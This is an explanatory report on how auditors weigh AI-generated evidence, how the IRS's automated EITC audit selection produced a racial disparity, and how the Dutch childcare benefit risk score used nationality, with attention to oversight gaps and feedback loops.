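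The two experiments only weakly support the same conclusion. Ulla and Commerford used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, the evidence that uncertainty changes the preference for learning algorithms would not be significant at the usual 5% level in either experiment. The effect of uncertainty also differed, making auditors rely less on the static algorithm in the first experiment but making participants rely more on the learning algorithm in the second. Neither experiment included a human specialist, so they can't show whether a learning algorithm closes the gap that Commerford and colleagues found.

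Participants read that a system could or couldn't learn, but they never saw either system do so. In *Study* (2025), an article from Ulla's business school, Gies Business, Ulla says that how a firm describes a system's capabilities can significantly influence how much people rely on it. This is useful for firms with a good system, but the same description could make auditors rely on a bad one.

A fuller explanation of the estimate may also help. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) gave 98 audit managers a case about an insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims. The audit firm's estimate was $588 million because it expected more driving, and so more accidents, than the insurer did. The estimate came from either human specialists or an AI system. It was accompanied by either a brief outline of the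 reasoning or the same outline plus the specific factors behind the driving forecast.

With the brief outline, managers proposed an average adjustment of $19.20 million when the estimate came from human specialists and $12.76 million when it came from AI. With the fuller explanation, the averages were $15.74 million and $16.66 million, so the penalty for AI disappeared. The average for AI rose by $3.90 million and the average for human specialists fell by $3.46 million, so the overall average barely changed, from about $16.0 million to $16.2 million. The original gap was clearly distinguishable from chance, but neither the rise nor the fall was on its own. A firm that adopts fuller explanations to get larger adjustments might therefore gain little if human specialists still produce half its estimates.

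Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2025) argue in *Coping with changing skill requirements* that audit firms' emphasis on AI skills makes experienced auditors who lack these skills feel inadequate, and that these auditors defend themselves by discounting advice that relies on AI. According to Moone (2026), in *Study*, the researchers ran two experiments with auditors in the Netherlands, using pen and paper to limit distractions.

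*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (2026) uses a case in which a client had chosen an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts future income into a value today. A lower rate makes an asset look more valuable. For example, a patent that brings in €1 million a year for ten years is worth about €6.1 million at 10% and €6.7 million at 8%. In every version of the case, a human specialist warned that the client's rate was aggressive. The specialist had relied heavily on AI in some versions and lightly in others.

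Before reading the case, auditors wrote about either their strongest or their weakest professional skill. Those who wrote about their weakest skill, often a digital one, gave less weight to the specialist who relied heavily on AI. They also judged this specialist less competent, although the qualifications and the conclusion were the same. Auditors who wrote about their strongest skill showed no such discount. The second experiment added a group who wrote about their commute. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did.

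Discounting the AI's advice in these experiments meant accepting management's aggressive figure, even though it could look like professional scepticism. The advice was always good, so the experiments didn't test whether auditors who feel more secure can still recognise bad advice. This matters because a writing exercise would be of little use to an audit firm if it made auditors accept any AI-supported estimate.

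### How clients respond to AI evidence

A client's managers respond to an auditor's adjustment before it reaches the accounts. Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie gave 115 financial executives a case about a fictional company's patent, in which the company and its auditor each used either human specialists or AI. According to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026), executives whose company used AI moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when it came from AI than when it came from human specialists, a difference of $1,045,391 in the patent's value. Executives whose company used only human specialists found the auditor's figure about equally reasonable from either source.

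*How Do Financial Executives Respond to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* also reports a survey of executives about their real companies. Managers viewed their own companies' use of AI fairly positively but seemed less sure about auditors' use of it.

An unwelcome surprise can turn clients against AI evidence. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, Godewatta, Phang and colleagues (2025) asked 100 financial executives to prepare for a meeting about an $8 million adjustment to a patent's value. Earlier talks with the auditor had led some to expect an adjustment of $7 million to $9 million and others to expect $3 million to $5 million.

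Executives who expected the larger amount aimed to settle at an average of $6.06 million when the evidence came from AI and $4.50 million when it came from human specialists. The order reversed among those who expected the smaller amount and were surprised by the adjustment, who aimed for $4.53 million with AI evidence and $5.19 million with human evidence. The most that executives would accept followed the same pattern, and for the surprised group it was $5.20 million with AI evidence and $6.02 million with human evidence. The reversal was clearer in these limits than in the goals, where it was only marginally significant even in a one-sided test.

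The auditors in the Heartland experiment had doubted that AI evidence would convince management. If Godewatta and colleagues are right, such doubts are justified mainly when the adjustment is unexpectedly large. An auditor could reduce the problem by warning the client to expect a large adjustment before presenting the AI's figure. But the executives in both experiments were judging fictional companies, and managers whose bonuses depend on the result may resist an adjustment whatever its source.

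### When auditors rely on AI too much

People in audit firms also worry that auditors will rely too much on AI. For *AI Use in Auditing* (2025), Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, including seven audit partners, four auditors or managers and two technology specialists. Most worked at or advised Big Four firms. The researchers asked about automation bias, complacency and deskilling, which means losing expertise through lack of practice or never acquiring it.

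The firms mostly used AI for narrow tasks, such as a first check of a large volume of documents before an auditor reviewed them. One Big Four firm's platform had more than 10,000 users in 14 countries. AI tools were generally optional, but audit managers who didn't use them had to explain why. Interviewees believed that limited use, training and visible processes would control the risks.

One partner said that if AI does the simple work, auditors lose the experience they need to review it, but if AI does the difficult work, they lose practice in judgement. Seethamraju and Hecimovic did not observe any loss of competence, but thought it might appear as the tools became more powerful. Several interviewees worried that junior auditors would lose interest in routine work, which could make them complacent. The researchers say the firms' confidence may be optimistic. Many of the interviewees also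 had a stake in the tools, and people who have lost a skill may not notice.

*Auditor judgment in the fourth industrial revolution* (Samiolo, Spence and Toh, 2024) is based on 44 in-depth interviews. According to Seethamraju and Hecimovic, it found that automating low-value tasks removes the deliberation through which junior auditors learn. This could eventually affect complex estimates too, because an auditor who has never worked through a simple valuation will find it hard to judge whether an AI system's valuation makes sense.

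Experiments on ready-made data tests for fraud also suggest that auditors can be too trusting. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors were less sceptical when they received such tests with little explanation than when they developed the tests themselves. Explaining how colleagues had developed the tests restored some of that scepticism. Commerford and Holman, however, found that explanations made managers more willing to use AI's estimates. The two findings are compatible if auditors who understand a method pay more attention to the evidence than to its source.

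### Whether aversion survives routine use

Participants in the Heartland experiment had almost no experience of AI in audits. They read a short description of a fictional system and used its estimate once. Today's auditors may know which system their firm uses, how often it has been right and what happened when a colleague ignored it. Commerford and colleagues recognised that familiarity could make auditors more willing to rely on AI. But they also cited earlier research in which people trusted an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, so experience could also make auditors less willing to rely on it.

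Recent evidence suggests that the reluctance persists. In a Caseware survey that Peecher and colleagues cite, 88% of auditors believed AI tools risk undermining professional judgement. Clients are divided. Half the finance leaders in a survey reported by Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) said AI had improved the quality of their latest audit, which covered their 2024 accounts. These surveys measure opinions, however, and an auditor who dislikes AI in principle may still accept its figures when a deadline is close.

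The type of task probably matters more than whether auditors like AI. The accountants in Choi and Xie's study tended to follow AI's categories even for uncertain transactions. Accepting a category takes one click, whereas accepting the AI system's estimate at Heartland meant telling a confident client that its accounts were wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because the human specialists' estimate required the same confrontation. But auditors who want to avoid a dispute may look for a reason to doubt the evidence against the client, and they can find one in the system's unfamiliarity. The same auditor could therefore accept AI's document checks without much scrutiny but dismiss its valuation.

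Results from practice don't yet settle whether auditors discount AI's estimates. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* reports that audit offices that adopted AI became more accurate in their opinions on internal controls and on clients' ability to stay in business. This suggests that auditors in these offices don't simply ignore AI, but they could still discount its estimates of loan losses.

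Audit firms could check whether their auditors are right to discount an AI system's estimates by recording three figures for each estimate: management's, the system's and the one in the final accounts. For loan losses, they could compare all three with actual defaults a few years later. Suppose management expected losses of €100 million, the AI system estimated €130 million and the auditor accepted €110 million. If defaults at many such banks averaged around €130 million, the auditors would have left most of management's bias in the accounts. If they averaged around €110 million, the auditors would have been right to discount the system's estimates.

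## How the US tax agency's audit selection hid a racial disparity

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, runs a large programme to audit people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. Software selects whom to audit, and nobody looks at its choices before they take effect, whereas an auditor who discounts an AI system's estimate has looked at it before the accounts are final. Unlike the experiments with auditors, the IRS programme provides evidence about group bias.

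The EITC is refundable, so the IRS pays out any part of it that exceeds the person's tax bill. For example, a father who owes $800 in tax and qualifies for a credit of $3,300 receives $2,500. For 2014, the maximum credit ranged from $496 for people without children to $6,143 for those with three or more, so its size depends heavily on which children a person may claim. A child must be related to the person in one of several listed ways, live with them for more than half the year and generally be under 19, or under 24 if a full-time student. About 25% of EITC payments are improper, and many observers blame these complicated rules.

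### From tax return to audit letter

When a single father files a return that claims his daughter, IRS staff have already planned how many returns of each type to audit that month. They use a model based on past results, such as how often audits led to a change and how often taxpayers replied, and managers settle the final plan. Neither the staff nor the managers choose whom to audit.

The father's return then goes through the Dependent Database, an automated system that the IRS introduced in 2001. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how it works. The system applies rules about details such as filing status and duplicate identification numbers. It also compares the return with outside records in the Federal Case Registry, which covers child support and custody, and Kidlink, which links children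 to their birth parents. If these records contradict the father's claim, the system flags his return.

A scoring model then estimates how likely an audit is to change each flagged return. The system ranks the returns by score and selects from the top until it reaches the planned number. No examiner reviews the selection, according to the Stanford-led study *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

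The father gets a letter asking him to prove that his daughter qualifies, for example with school records that show her address. For 2014 returns, the IRS carried out 94% of EITC audits by mail and about two-thirds of them before paying the refund. In these pre-refund audits, it holds back the credit until the audit ends.

If the father replies, an IRS employee reads his documents and either accepts the return or changes it. If he doesn't, the IRS generally disallows the credit. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the audits that the Dependent Database selected ended because the taxpayer didn't respond.

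The employee who reads the documents can clear the father but can't prevent his audit. No person reviews the selection itself, because this employee sees a return the software selected but not the ones it skipped, and had no part in writing the selection rules.

### How researchers estimated race

The IRS doesn't collect taxpayers' race, so nobody could directly count how many Black taxpayers it audited. Elzayn and colleagues instead estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They studied about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, including 780,000 that the IRS audited.

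The calculation starts with the share of the population that is Black, about 12%. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, and the surname is twice as common. The taxpayer also lives in an area that is home to four times as large a share of the Black population as of everyone else. The odds that this person is Black are

(0.12 / 0.88) × 3 × 2 × 4 ≈ 3.3,

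which is a probability of about 77%. Multiplying the three numbers assumes that names and neighbourhoods are independent among people of the same race. This is probably false, because relatives who share a surname often live near each other, but the researchers got similar results when they used location alone.

A 77% guess would be a poor basis for a decision about one person, but millions of such guesses can put limits on the gap between two groups. Elzayn and colleagues used the probabilities to calculate two estimates of the gap, one that should be too low and one that should be too high. An invented example shows why.

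| Probability of being Black | Taxpayers | Audits | Audits of Black taxpayers (unknown to the researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 14 | 6 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 36 | 32 |

The two rows include 1,000 Black taxpayers, 200 in the first and 800 in the second. The IRS audited 38 of these 1,000 (3.8%) and 12 of the 1,000 other taxpayers (1.2%), so the true gap is 2.6 percentage points.

One calculation divides the audits in each row according to the probability that a taxpayer in that row is Black. It assigns 20% of the first 14 audits and 80% of the other 36 to Black taxpayers, for a total of 31.6 audits, or an audit rate of 3.16%. The rate for others is 1.84%, so the estimated gap is 1.32 percentage points. This estimate is too low because the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others in the same row, and dividing audits by probability leaves out that difference.

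The other calculation draws a straight line through the two audit rates, 1.4% and 3.6%, and extends it to probabilities of zero and 100%, which gives a gap of 3.67 percentage points. This estimate is too high because it attributes the whole difference between the rows to race, although people in the second row were audited more often regardless of race, perhaps because they had lower incomes.

In the real data, the low calculation gave an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. The high calculation gave a ratio of 4.7. The true ratio lies between them if the two patterns in the example also hold in reality. To check, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found both patterns. Records from six other states gave similar results. The upper limit is less certain for people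 who don't claim the EITC.

The gap was similar in the four other tax years the researchers examined, the latest of which was 2018. IRS analysts have also confirmed that a disparity exists, according to GAO. For its own research, the IRS now estimates race from names and locations, but officials said it would not use these estimates to choose whom to audit.

### What the software was looking for

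The Dependent Database doesn't use race as an input, so the gap doesn't come from treating identical returns differently. In Elzayn and colleagues' main breakdown, different audit rates among people who claim the EITC explain 70% to 73% of the gap, while Black taxpayers' higher rate of claiming the credit explains only about a fifth. Other ways of dividing up the gap give different shares. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023) reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits.

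Black claimants tended to underpay by more than other claimants, but this did not fully explain why the IRS audited them more often. The researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of returns that the IRS had chosen at random and checked almost line by line. They found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. The claimants who had underpaid the most were disproportionately not Black.

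The software's target explains much of this. According to public documents, the Dependent Database looks for people who claim refundable credits they don't qualify for. It could instead look for the largest total underpayment, which includes tax on income that people hide. Suppose the IRS can audit two of these four invented returns:

| Taxpayer | Overclaimed credits | Unpaid tax on hidden income | Total |
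|---|---|---|---|
| Uncle whose nephew lives elsewhere | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Grandmother whose grandson moved out in May | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Builder who hides most of his income | $1,500 | $9,000 | $10,500 |
| Caterer who hides some of her income | $500 | $5,500 | $6,000 |

If the software looks for overclaimed credits, it selects the uncle and the grandmother, and the IRS finds $7,000. If it looks for the total, it selects the builder and the caterer, and the IRS finds $16,500.

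Changing the target also changes the racial mix of the people selected. By the researchers' lower estimate, about 27% of Black claimants and 16% of other claimants had wrongly claimed a child or other dependent. One likely reason is that Black Americans are less likely to be married. A man who lives with his partner and helps support her child can qualify to claim the child only if the couple is married, which makes him the child's stepfather. But the people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

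Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate audit selection under different targets, keeping the overall EITC audit rate the same. For each target, they simulated one system that predicted the amounts and one that was given the true amounts.

| How the IRS selects EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | 2.88 |
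| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | 2.61 |
| Overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | 1.88 |
| Total underpayment, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | 0.26 |
| Total underpayment, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | 0.45 |

Choosing returns by predicted overclaimed credits produces audit rates close to the actual ones, which suggests that the IRS's systems do something similar. The real selection process is confidential, so the researchers couldn't publish its details. Choosing returns by predicted total underpayment wouldn't produce equal rates either, because the IRS would then audit non-Black claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants.

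The simulations can't show whether people would have chosen more fairly, because nobody asked examiners to select from the same returns. The IRS audited Black and other taxpayers in person at similar rates, but those audits covered different taxpayers and issues.

IRS officials told GAO that the agency focuses on credits because the rate of improper EITC payments is high and these audits are quick. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Selecting returns by total underpayment instead would raise the cost of EITC audits nearly tenfold, so the agency might have to do fewer of them at first. But Elzayn and colleagues found that the extra money recovered would far exceed the extra cost. They also point out that Congress doesn't require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other underpayments.

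Another choice of target is whether the software predicts the chance of an underpayment or its size. Stanford HAI, describing an earlier version of the study, reported that looking for any underpayment of at least $100 would lead to more audits of Black taxpayers, while looking for large amounts would lead to fewer. In the later version, the researchers found that the choice between predicting the chance of an overclaimed credit and its size did not drive the gap.

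### Missing fathers and an ageing model

Even if the agency had known exactly who had overclaimed credits and chosen audits on that basis, it would have audited Black claimants more often, by 1.08 percentage points. The actual gap was 1.96 points, so nearly half of it appears to have another cause.

One likely cause is poor information about families. The IRS can't see who lives with whom, so it infers this from incomplete records. Elzayn and colleagues found that the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers were substantially more likely to lack information about the father, while information about the mother was missing at roughly equal rates. If the daughter's birth record in the earlier example doesn't name her father, Kidlink can't confirm his claim, so his return is more likely to be flagged than if it could. According to GAO, IRS researchers also found that errors in inferring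 family circumstances seem to raise the audit risk for Black claimants.

The Federal Case Registry's custody records may also be wrong about which parent a child lives with, because parents have to report changes themselves. In 2011, the IRS judged the registry too unreliable to justify freezing refunds outside the normal audit process. It still used the registry to select people for audits before paying their refunds, which also delays the payments.

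The scoring model, which the IRS used from 2009 until 2024, was another weak point. It had 44 rules that predicted a change to the return, each with a confidence value, and it based the final score on the number of rules a return triggered and the total of their values. Under some conditions, triggering additional rules could lower a return's score. An average can fall in the same way. If a return triggers a rule with a value of 0.9 and then another with a value of 0.5, its average drops from 0.9 to 0.7. IRS researchers named outdated models as a possible cause of the racial gap, but this quirk alone doesn't show which group the model disadvantaged.

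### What the annual review missed

IRS managers, programmers and other staff meet every year to review the Dependent Database's selection criteria and its results from the previous year, and they keep detailed notes. Unlike the employees who read taxpayers' documents, they can see how the whole system performs and change its rules.

GAO found that these reviews did not consider all the inputs and assumptions that could reveal demographic bias. The notes showed that staff had discussed some rules, but not that they had checked all of them systematically. Some risk scores differed by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The documents supporting the rules also dated from 2001 and did not include the agency's reasons for adopting them. Officials said, however, that they had regularly evaluated how well the rules performed.

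Measuring the racial gap took a new statistical method, but anyone who read the list of scores could have found the ones that differed by sex. The reviewers had no guidance to look for demographic bias. They relied mainly on the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without a change to the return. A low no-change rate suggests that the IRS is auditing people who made mistakes, but it doesn't show whom the agency passes over. Software that finds only overclaimed credits can have a low no-change rate without ever selecting the builder who hides $9,000 of tax.

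### When taxpayers don't reply

The no-change rate can also look better than it should, because the IRS counts an audit as a change if it withholds a refund after getting no reply or insufficient documents.

Suppose the IRS audits 100 claims for nieces and nephews and 100 claims for student expenses. In the first group, 30 people don't reply and 28 of the other 70 prove their claims. In the second, 10 people don't reply and 30 of the other 90 prove their claims. The no-change rate is 28% for nieces and nephews and 30% for student expenses, so claims for nieces and nephews look like the better target. But among people who replied, 40% of those claiming nieces and nephews proved their claims, compared with 33% of those claiming student expenses.

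The IRS uses past results to plan its audits, so it could audit more people who are unlikely to answer its letters. Their failure to reply would then keep the no-change rate low, which would make the plan seem right. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely than others to respond to the agency's letters. People on low incomes may also find it harder to reply because they move more often, have limited English or lack bank records.

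It is unclear how much this feedback adds to the racial gap. IRS officials told GAO that past research didn't suggest that many of the people who didn't reply would have qualified for the EITC. They also estimated that the agency overstates noncompliance to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. In recent years, planners have aimed mainly to maximise the money that audits recover or protect. This may not solve the problem, because refunds withheld from people who don't reply presumably count as protected money.

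### The agency's response and its newer systems

The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which included calculating the no-change rate with and without unanswered audits, checking the reliability of the outside databases, and writing guidance on finding demographic bias in the Dependent Database. In January 2025, the agency gave target dates for four of the six, ranging from June 2025 to January 2026, according to GAO's page on the recommendations.

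By December 2025, the IRS had implemented only two of the 16 recommendations made across this report and two others, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so at least four of this report's six were still outstanding.

The IRS replaced the old scoring model in 2024 with one that uses modern machine learning. In a pilot, the new model selected mostly different returns, and a smaller share of its audits ended with no change to the tax owed. But many ended with the taxpayer not replying or sending insufficient documents. GAO warned that the new model may still reflect biases. The Stanford-led study covers returns only up to 2018, so it can't show whether the new model has narrowed the racial gap.

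People have a larger role in many of the agency's other AI systems. In June 2025, the IRS had 126 AI projects. Of these, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those 43 were in operation. According to GAO, in most of the 43, the AI produces a risk score or recommendation and an official decides whether to pursue the case. The official can stop an unnecessary audit but is unlikely to notice a racial gap by looking only at flagged returns.

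Fewer people are available to look for such patterns. The team that oversees the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025. In March 2025, the IRS also suspended a panel of experts that had checked AI systems before they went into use. A new policy in February 2026 restored expert review for systems the agency considers high-impact.

Staff cuts also make it harder to move from quick checks of credits to audits of business income, which take more time and skill. Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and that its headcount has barely changed since, despite more than 4,000 hires in 2026. The agency's head wants AI to help the remaining staff do more. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that by September 2026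 the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

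## The Dutch childcare benefit risk score

Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority used software to choose which childcare benefit applications an official should check before payment. As in American audit selection, people became involved only after the software had chosen the cases. The officials decided each claim without knowing why the software had picked it.

Childcare benefit covers part of the fees for registered childcare, up to 96% for parents on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The state pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents have to repay any excess. Poorer families receive larger benefits, so they can end up with larger debts. The benefits section of the tax authority, now a separate agency called Dienst Toeslagen, ran the scheme for about 583,000 households.

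### How the score worked

Every month, a computer system drafted decisions on new applications and on changes to existing ones. Before the agency paid, a second system, the risk classification model, scored each draft from 0 to 1 for the risk that the application contained mistakes. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament dated 26 November.

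Staff built the model from applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The model used several dozen indicators, such as income, benefit debts, the number of children and the distance between home and daycare, and it also considered them in combination. For example, two people registered at one address could be a single parent and a child, or two adults with no child living there, which is less common among people claiming childcare benefit.

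The applications with the highest scores went to officials. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), puts the number at 100 a month. The agency later counted about 26,000 childcare selections between 2014 and 2019, or more than 350 a month. The number varied with how many officials were available, but that alone hardly explains such a large difference.

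### How nationality entered the score

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch. Among people without Dutch nationality, the model did not distinguish between a Swede and a Ghanaian.

The ministry gave two reasons for including the indicator. A criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and had collected benefits in their names. Staff had also found that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013 and, after hearing the agency's explanation, concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could have a discriminatory effect.

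The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found the use of nationality in the risk score discriminatory. Foreigners can claim the benefit if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the nationality indicator did not measure lawful residence. A German registered with a Dutch municipality could qualify like a Dutch citizen, but got a higher risk score. An indicator that combined nationality with registration or a valid residence permit would have been a better measure of who was entitled to the benefit.

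The regulator and Amnesty International agree on what the model did but classify it differently. The regulator did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the practice racial profiling, because the report counts nationality as part of ethnicity.

The agency dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict mistakes. In November 2019, staff examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year and found that people without Dutch nationality were still over-represented, as were single parents, families with incomes below €20,000 and people who lived far from their daycare centre.

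Part of this pattern may reflect who receives large benefits, as the ministry pointed out. Proxies are another likely cause. A 2022 analysis found that an indicator called "age-BSN" had a discriminatory effect. The BSN is a personal number that people born in the Netherlands get as babies and immigrants get when they register, so an indicator based on it could help the model pick out immigrants without using nationality.

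### What the reviewing official was told

Officials were not told why an application had scored high. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that they could not see which indicators had produced the score. It quoted a written statement from the tax authority that the official handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. Amnesty International, which relied on the regulator's report, also writes that officials were given no reason for a high score. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, officials did not know the score either. These accounts all go back to the tax authority or its ministry, but they are consistent.

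Officials knew that the application had been selected for review. They may have known that the software had selected it, because the agency had written guidance for handling cases from the model. They could see what the parent had entered, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that they also looked at nationality, which affects the right to benefits. An official could therefore see that a mother was Ghanaian without knowing that her nationality was one reason her application had been selected.

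Hiding the score can help, because an official who sees a score of 0.97 may start looking for a reason to reject the application, while one who doesn't see it has to judge the evidence. But an official who knows that a file comes from a pile of suspicious cases can become suspicious without seeing the score.

Giving officials the reason for a high score would also have made the check easier. If a mother scored high mainly because her daycare centre was 12 kilometres from her home, an official who knew this could phone her, learn that the centre was next to her workplace, and approve the payment. Without the reason, the official would have to check the whole application against the legal requirements. In practice, some officials asked for a few documents, while others demanded full evidence covering a longer period.

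Knowing why files were selected could also have exposed the bias. An official who kept reading "not a Dutch citizen" on files that turned out to be in order could have complained about the indicator. Without the reasons, officials could only notice that many of the files concerned foreigners, and they had no unselected files for comparison.

Officials lowered or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the cases that the model selected, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), Dienst Toeslagen's own study of what happened after selection. They left the amount unchanged or raised it in the rest, so they did not treat every high-scoring application as wrong. These figures can't show whether officials showed automation bias, because nobody knows how many of the applications contained mistakes. There is also no comparison with people alone,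 because nobody asked officials to choose cases from the same pool without the model.

### From selection to debt

Selection delayed payment. Parents with a new claim waited one to several months for their money, which could itself cause financial trouble. Parents who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested. Amnesty describes the immediate effect more broadly as a suspension of payments.

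When an official suspected a mistake, the parents usually got a letter demanding proof. According to Amnesty, parents who asked what was wrong or which document was missing often got no answer. The official could not have explained the score, but should have been able to name a missing document.

The agency was supposed to send a reminder and wait for a second deadline to pass before stopping a benefit. In some procedures, it stopped the benefit in the same letter as the reminder. It often sent no reminder. Dienst Toeslagen examined 100 childcare claims that officials had stopped after the model selected them. In 88 of these cases, the parent had not replied or had sent incomplete documents. The agency had sent a reminder in only six of those 88.

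Until October 2019, officials could demand back a parent's entire childcare benefit if she had paid slightly less than her share of the costs. Suppose a year of daycare costs €12,000, of which the state pays €10,800 and the mother should pay €1,200, but she pays only €1,000. If the agency had based her benefit on the €11,800 that the daycare centre received, she would have been entitled to 90% of that, or €10,620, and would have owed €180. Instead, officials could treat the whole claim as invalid and demand all €10,800 back.

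A large debt could then make the mother look dishonest. Officials could label people as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", which barred them from a personal payment plan. Amnesty reports that the authority attached this label by default to supposed fraudsters who owed more than €3,000. The agency's figures show 3,085 such labels for about 26,000 childcare selections, or 12%. The rate was 1% for rent benefit, where debts were probably smaller. Some families lost their homes because they could not pay the rent or mortgage.

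### The score, the law and the officials

*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a second letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, dated 8 December, says that the score affected who came under scrutiny, while the strict reading of the law determined how much they could lose. People with high scores were more likely to face a large correction because officials applied the rules strictly when they reviewed a file.

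Dienst Toeslagen's study offers a partial test. The agency compared 600 childcare claims selected by the model with 600 it had checked because the benefit was large. Each set included 100 claims from people the government had already recognised as victims of the affair. Among the other 500, it had recognised 146 applicants as victims in the first set and 145 in the second. Parents selected without the model seem to have fared about as badly. The agency found no sign that officials treated people more harshly when the model had selected them.

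For this comparison, the researchers drew equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each source, so they could not test whether officials stopped benefits more often when the model had selected the claim. They recorded only which steps officials took and did not judge whether the decisions were right.

The agency went too far when it concluded that nationality and other sensitive personal data had played no role in the manual reviews. It based this conclusion on finding no references to such data in the 2,400 childcare and rent files it examined, but an official can be influenced by a nationality without writing it down. For much of the period, nationality had already affected which files officials received.

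Officials themselves also profiled people by nationality when investigating organised fraud. From July 2013, the agency regularly counted applications by nationality to look for unusual activity. In 2014, it responded to a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians by retrieving data on every Ghanaian who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator's decision to fine the finance minister, there were 6,074 of them, which is at least 40 times the number of people in the alert.

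Unlike the model, these searches could include Dutch citizens with a second nationality. Removing the nationality indicator from the score would not have stopped these searches. Amnesty also reports that officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". The ministry first told parliament that one group of the fraud investigations had not used the model, but later found that staff had added the model's risk scores to some of them.

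### How selective checks confirm a score

The model's first training examples included cases from the forerunner of a tax authority register of suspected fraud. Staff later added officials' decisions on applications that the model itself had selected, and decisions about people on a watch list, whose every application or change went to an official.

This is a problem if officials check the people whom the software selects more thoroughly than others. Suppose 1,000 Dutch parents and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and 300 in each group have made a small mistake. Officials demand full evidence from the foreign parents and find 270 of their mistakes. They check the Dutch parents quickly and find 60. The records show a mistake rate of 27% for foreign parents and 6% for Dutch parents, although the true rate is 30% in both groups.

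A model trained on these records will rate foreign parents as 4.5 times as risky. Officials who receive more of these parents' files will find more of their mistakes, which will make the next version of the model seem even more justified. Counting a failure to reply as a mistake can make this worse, as in the American tax audits.

So the fact that officials lowered or stopped 60% to 70% of selected claims doesn't prove that the model was accurate. That figure can include parents who missed a small payment or didn't answer a letter. Some of the decisions were also wrong. In the agency's sample of 600 childcare claims from the model, 67 parents objected or asked for a review, and 46 of them succeeded. Parents with good cases are probably more likely to object, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of all the decisions were wrong.

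Checking randomly chosen applications can break the loop, provided officials check them as thoroughly as the selected ones. The agency trained the model on some random cases. The nationality indicator also lost influence over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from foreigners, so the data did not simply reinforce the original suspicion. But a new indicator could make an old one redundant, so the agency could drop nationality because it added nothing to the prediction, even if other indicators carried much of the same information.

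The agency has used random samples and a statistical analysis of bias to test the criteria a newer model uses to select rent benefit claims.

### Findings, fines and compensation

In July 2017, the tax authority told the data protection regulator that it did not use nationality to select childcare claims for extra checks and held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities. In April 2019, the head of its benefits section admitted that this statement had been wrong or incomplete.

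In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The committee had examined the whole system of fraud enforcement, so the government did not resign over the risk score alone. The cabinet then acknowledged that the authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

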